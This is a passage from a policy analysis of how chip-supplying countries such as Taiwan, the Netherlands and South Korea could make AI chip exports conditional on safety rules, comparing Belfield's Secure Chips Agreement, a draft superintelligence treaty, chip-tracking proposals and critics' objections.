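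Under the plan, a government would first pass laws requiring frontier developers to assess the risks before a large training run, protect their models from theft, let auditors check how they use their data centres and submit to independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would then check whether the government was meeting a common standard. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that had not passed this check. A country that failed could bring its rules up to standard and apply again.

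The agreement would mainly target "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers by leaving training unregulated, as tax havens attract profits with low taxes. A haven could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because developers need each new generation to stay competitive. The agreement would leave most of the chip trade alone, since the best AI chips are less than 1 percent of high-end chips. It would also need only a few companies to cooperate. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each item on the international control list for nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59.

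Belfield expects the agreement to grow out of existing export controls. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow, then security features built into the chips. In the last phase, governments would refuse chips to countries without adequate AI rules. The earlier phases would also help the US government catch smugglers, so it might support them even if it cared little about safety.

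The plan has become harder to carry out since Belfield wrote it in September 2024, when an American executive order still required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The agreement needs the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to take part, but only the Netherlands, through EU law, and South Korea now have national laws that put binding safety duties on frontier developers. A strict agency would therefore have to fail three of the five founders, including the United States, the most powerful. Those three could pass the missing laws first, or they could exempt themselves, as the United States did with the global minimum tax.

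Belfield's explanation of why suppliers would join has a related problem. States with strict rules would not want to send chips to a haven that undercut them, which gives the Netherlands a good reason to take part. This reason is weaker for Taiwan because it has few rules that a haven could undercut.

Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and foreign efforts to make chips. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent being told how to regulate AI, much as some countries resent the nuclear treaty for allowing only some states to have a dangerous technology. China might regard the agreement as hostile, although it would offer China a way to regain access to chips it can't buy now.

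### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the South Korean threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need inspectors' approval. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.

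The treaty would also control the supply chain, from memory and processor factories to server assembly.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selling AI chips to a member | Presumed approved, but tracked |
| Selling chipmaking equipment to a member | Needs the consent of every state on the governing council |
| Selling either one to a non-member | Presumed refused |
| Making AI chips where inspectors can't track them | Must stop |

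Equipment gets stricter treatment than chips because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. Without stricter rules on equipment, a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

The governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Taiwan could hardly accept this, because equipment sales would need the council's consent, and China could block every new lithography machine that ASML wanted to send to TSMC. Scher and colleagues recognise that Taiwan's status is awkward, and suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement would settle how inspectors enter Taiwan's factories, but China could still block equipment sales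 to them.

Other articles would be almost as hard for suppliers to accept. The treaty would restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, while TSMC and ASML depend on customers returning for improved products. The council could also cap how many chips the world produces each year. A member that withdrew would have to hand over its advanced chipmaking equipment or make it permanently unusable, which for Taiwan would mean giving up its main industry.

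The two plans give suppliers different roles. In Belfield's agreement, the five supplier states decide together who may buy chips. In the draft treaty, the United States and China make the main decisions and the other suppliers carry them out. The council could later add states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands might qualify, but China would be unlikely to admit Taiwan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

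### Keeping track of chips after delivery

Both plans need a way to tell where chips are and how they are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites, which makes the sites harder to spot, but all the chips still come through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras.

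Remote methods would be less intrusive, but most need years of development. One estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. Another method would slow the connections between chips so that a buyer could run finished models but not train a large one.

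The most powerful feature would make a chip stop working unless somebody kept renewing its licence. Whoever issued the licences would keep some influence for as long as the chip was in use. Buyers would have to trust the issuer not to shut down their data centres during an unrelated dispute.

### How buyers react to tracking and shut-off features

In July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited American politicians' demands for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had said that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them off remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also had no kill switches and should not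 have them, because hackers would exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The demands that worried China had come partly from Congress. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location no later than six months after the bill became law. Sellers would also have to tell the government if they learned that chips had gone somewhere they shouldn't. A bipartisan group introduced a version in the House, and the White House's AI plan that July recommended exploring location checks. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025.

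Nvidia has been more flexible about tracking than about shut-off. Reber had no objection to optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software customers could install to show which country their chips were in.

China's response is weak evidence about how other buyers would behave, because Beijing already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and a security scare gave it a convenient reason to tell them to. But the episode shows that a control feature can make buyers trust a supplier less before anyone has built it. Buyers' reactions probably depend a great deal on who would control the feature, and China feared that a rival government would. An American developer might accept a location check that its own government required but refuse chips that officials in Taipei could turn off.

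### If Taiwan acts alone, and if South Korea joins it

A supplier that imposes a safety condition on its own may lose customers and achieve very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers buy 100 units of advanced AI chips a year, 90 from TSMC and 10 from Samsung. Taiwan then requires TSMC to sell only to developers that pass a safety test, and developers who buy 20 of the 100 units want to avoid the test.

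In the first year, Samsung can raise its output only to 15 units. The developers avoiding the test outbid everyone else for all 15, and Samsung's other customers move to TSMC. The developers avoiding the test still need 5 more units, and they have to take the test to get them from TSMC. By the fifth year, Samsung can make 30 units, so these developers don't need TSMC.

If South Korea imposes the same condition, they have no other foundry to go to. Assume they take the test for 18 units and cancel their orders for the other 2.

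| | TSMC's sales | Samsung's sales | Chips sold without a test to developers avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Taiwan alone, first year | 85 | 15 | 15 |
| Taiwan alone, fifth year | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Taiwan and South Korea | 88 | 10 | 0 |

In the first year, Taiwan loses few orders and might think its rule is working, but three-quarters of the chips it wanted to cover escape the test. By the fifth year, it has lost more than a fifth of its sales and changed nothing. If it acts with South Korea, it loses about 2 units.

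However, South Korea would give up a lot by joining, because staying out would triple Samsung's sales. The Netherlands could reduce that temptation by setting conditions on the sale of ASML's machines. Samsung can't expand its most advanced production without them, so the conditions could stop a lenient foundry from growing. According to Sim and colleagues, ASML sells only about 40 of its most advanced machines a year, so the Dutch government could easily notice a large expansion.

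The example overstates how well Samsung could replace TSMC, since Samsung's technology lags behind, and it leaves out the American alternatives. Intel also makes chips for other companies, and TSMC has factories in Arizona. If Taiwan's rule covered only chips made in Taiwan, customers could avoid it by ordering from TSMC's Arizona factories. Moving those orders would also weaken the silicon shield. Taiwan could try to apply the rule to TSMC's American factories as well, but the US government would almost certainly object.

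### What each supplier would gain and lose

The Netherlands would find it easiest to join an agreement. It already has strict AI rules under EU law, and the agreement would extend similar rules to countries that EU law doesn't cover. ASML would lose sales in countries without adequate AI rules, but Dutch export controls already stop many of its sales to China, the largest of these markets.

South Korea would gain some protection as a host of data centres, because its competitors would have to adopt safety rules too. But it would give up the chance to win TSMC's customers, and its memory makers' large factories in China might face new restrictions. Japan would have to write the binding rules it has so far avoided. Some of its chipmaking materials are easier to replace than an EUV machine, so a safety condition would give buyers more reason to develop substitutes.

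Taiwan might gain a formal role in an international system, which matters to a government that few states recognise. Joint rules would also keep its customers from switching to Samsung to avoid a safety test. But Taiwan would need a much stronger AI law, and any country it refused to supply would have less reason to care about Taiwan's safety.

The agreement would close the main escape routes only if the United States took part. Nvidia, Intel and Micron are American, and the supply chain depends on American design software. If all five joined, a haven could turn only to China. China has few good AI chips to spare now, but the agreement would work less well as China's chip industry improved.

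The United States could also block an agreement that it disliked. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that Washington might respond even to a modest joint effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea by putting conditions on chip licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, imposing semiconductor tariffs or using its security relationships as pressure. The last of these is the most serious for Taiwan and South Korea, and it is why a supplier's leverage depends so much on its ability to withstand retaliation. Belfield considers whether allies excluded by the United States could pool their chip technology, talent and energy in their own AI project, but doubts that the East Asian allies could replace American protection.

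Many of these governments have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter under which signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The letter was aimed mainly at a Chinese organisation, and nobody has established that the department sent it, but its wording is broad enough to cover a safety agreement among suppliers that excluded the United States. If Washington itself wanted a supplier safety agreement, Pax Silica would give it most of the members it needed.

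### The case against trying

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries other than the United States and China should stop trying to control how frontier AI is developed. By this account, European rules survive only while they are easy to follow, because a developer that found one a real burden would ask the American government to intervene. Such rules worked better when mid-level officials could settle them quietly, as they did with European privacy law, but AI now gets too much political attention for that.

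Leicht also believes such attempts backfire. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation. Advocates elsewhere lose influence at home because they seem to be asking their country to make sacrifices for the rest of the world. Leicht would prefer them to work on protecting their own countries from AI-enabled crime, cyberattacks and economic decline.

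The argument that foreign rules can't bind American developers is stronger than the argument about a backlash, for which Leicht offers little evidence beyond a reading of the political mood. But the stronger argument has exceptions. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025 despite American objections, though it has not yet tested the code with a large fine.

Most of Leicht's criticism concerns rules on selling AI models, not chips. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". That seems right for a complete halt in deliveries, which would ruin the supplier too, but less clearly right for a cheap safety test that several suppliers require together, as the example of Taiwan and South Korea suggests. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, want middle powers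 to threaten the United States jointly. Leicht objects that each member would gain a great deal by abandoning the others, and the example of Taiwan and South Korea supports this objection.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is pessimistic for a different reason. It describes binding coordination on many aspects of AI as "close to impossible" at present, because private companies hold so much of the power and rival states don't trust one another. It says progress may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction too damaging, such as AI failures freezing a financial market or people discovering that they don't control a model. The paper doesn't call a crisis desirable, but it urges governments and companies to prepare for one, for instance by sharing information about AI failures, so that they can agree on binding rules quickly when it comes. Chesterman and Hall's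 *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) calls on governments to start building an international AI agency now.

A serious accident could well change American policy, which is the largest obstacle to a supply condition. But waiting for one is especially risky for suppliers, because their leverage may not last. If the crisis comes after the United States has built enough factories of its own, Taiwan's consent will matter much less. Scher and colleagues warn more generally that supply chain bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes. Governments could set up a chip registry before a crisis, since almost any agreement would need one and it would take time to build.

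### Bargaining for access or a role in inspection

Other researchers advise these countries to use their position, but mostly for purposes other than safety. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that a country with existing industrial strengths concentrate on one or two parts of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have done. It also recommends that the country block foreign takeovers of key companies and offer its products to AI developers in return for guaranteed access to their models or to computing power. Brookings also wants middle powers to pool their strengths, but argues that using their supply positions to apply pressure would invite the confrontation they should avoid.

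In an interview that Reed summarised, Leicht proposed the more ambitious goal of allied democracies building their own frontier models, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years.

A government that trades its leverage for access has less of it left for safety, but a single deal could serve both. In return for reliable deliveries of memory, South Korea could ask a developer to let its AI safety institute test new models before release. The developer badly wants that memory, and the test would be part of a bargain instead of a threat. One difficulty is that SK hynix and Samsung, not the government, sell the memory. Sim and colleagues point out that no one has worked out how a free-market state should persuade its companies to pursue its foreign policy, and that pressing them too hard might discourage people from founding such companies.

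Suppliers could also help check compliance and leave enforcement to larger states. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when the United States and China can't verify each other's AI, capable middle powers can gain influence by running the audits and certification that both need. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, similarly says that middle powers can't enforce a pause in AI development but can draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other.

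Chip-supplying countries have an advantage over other middle powers in raising safety standards. TSMC knows how many AI chips it makes, and ASML knows where it has delivered its machines. If Taiwan and the Netherlands gave those figures to an international registry, it would be much harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. Honest buyers would have little reason to look for other suppliers, provided that the registry kept their business secrets, and the US government already wants better records to catch smugglers.
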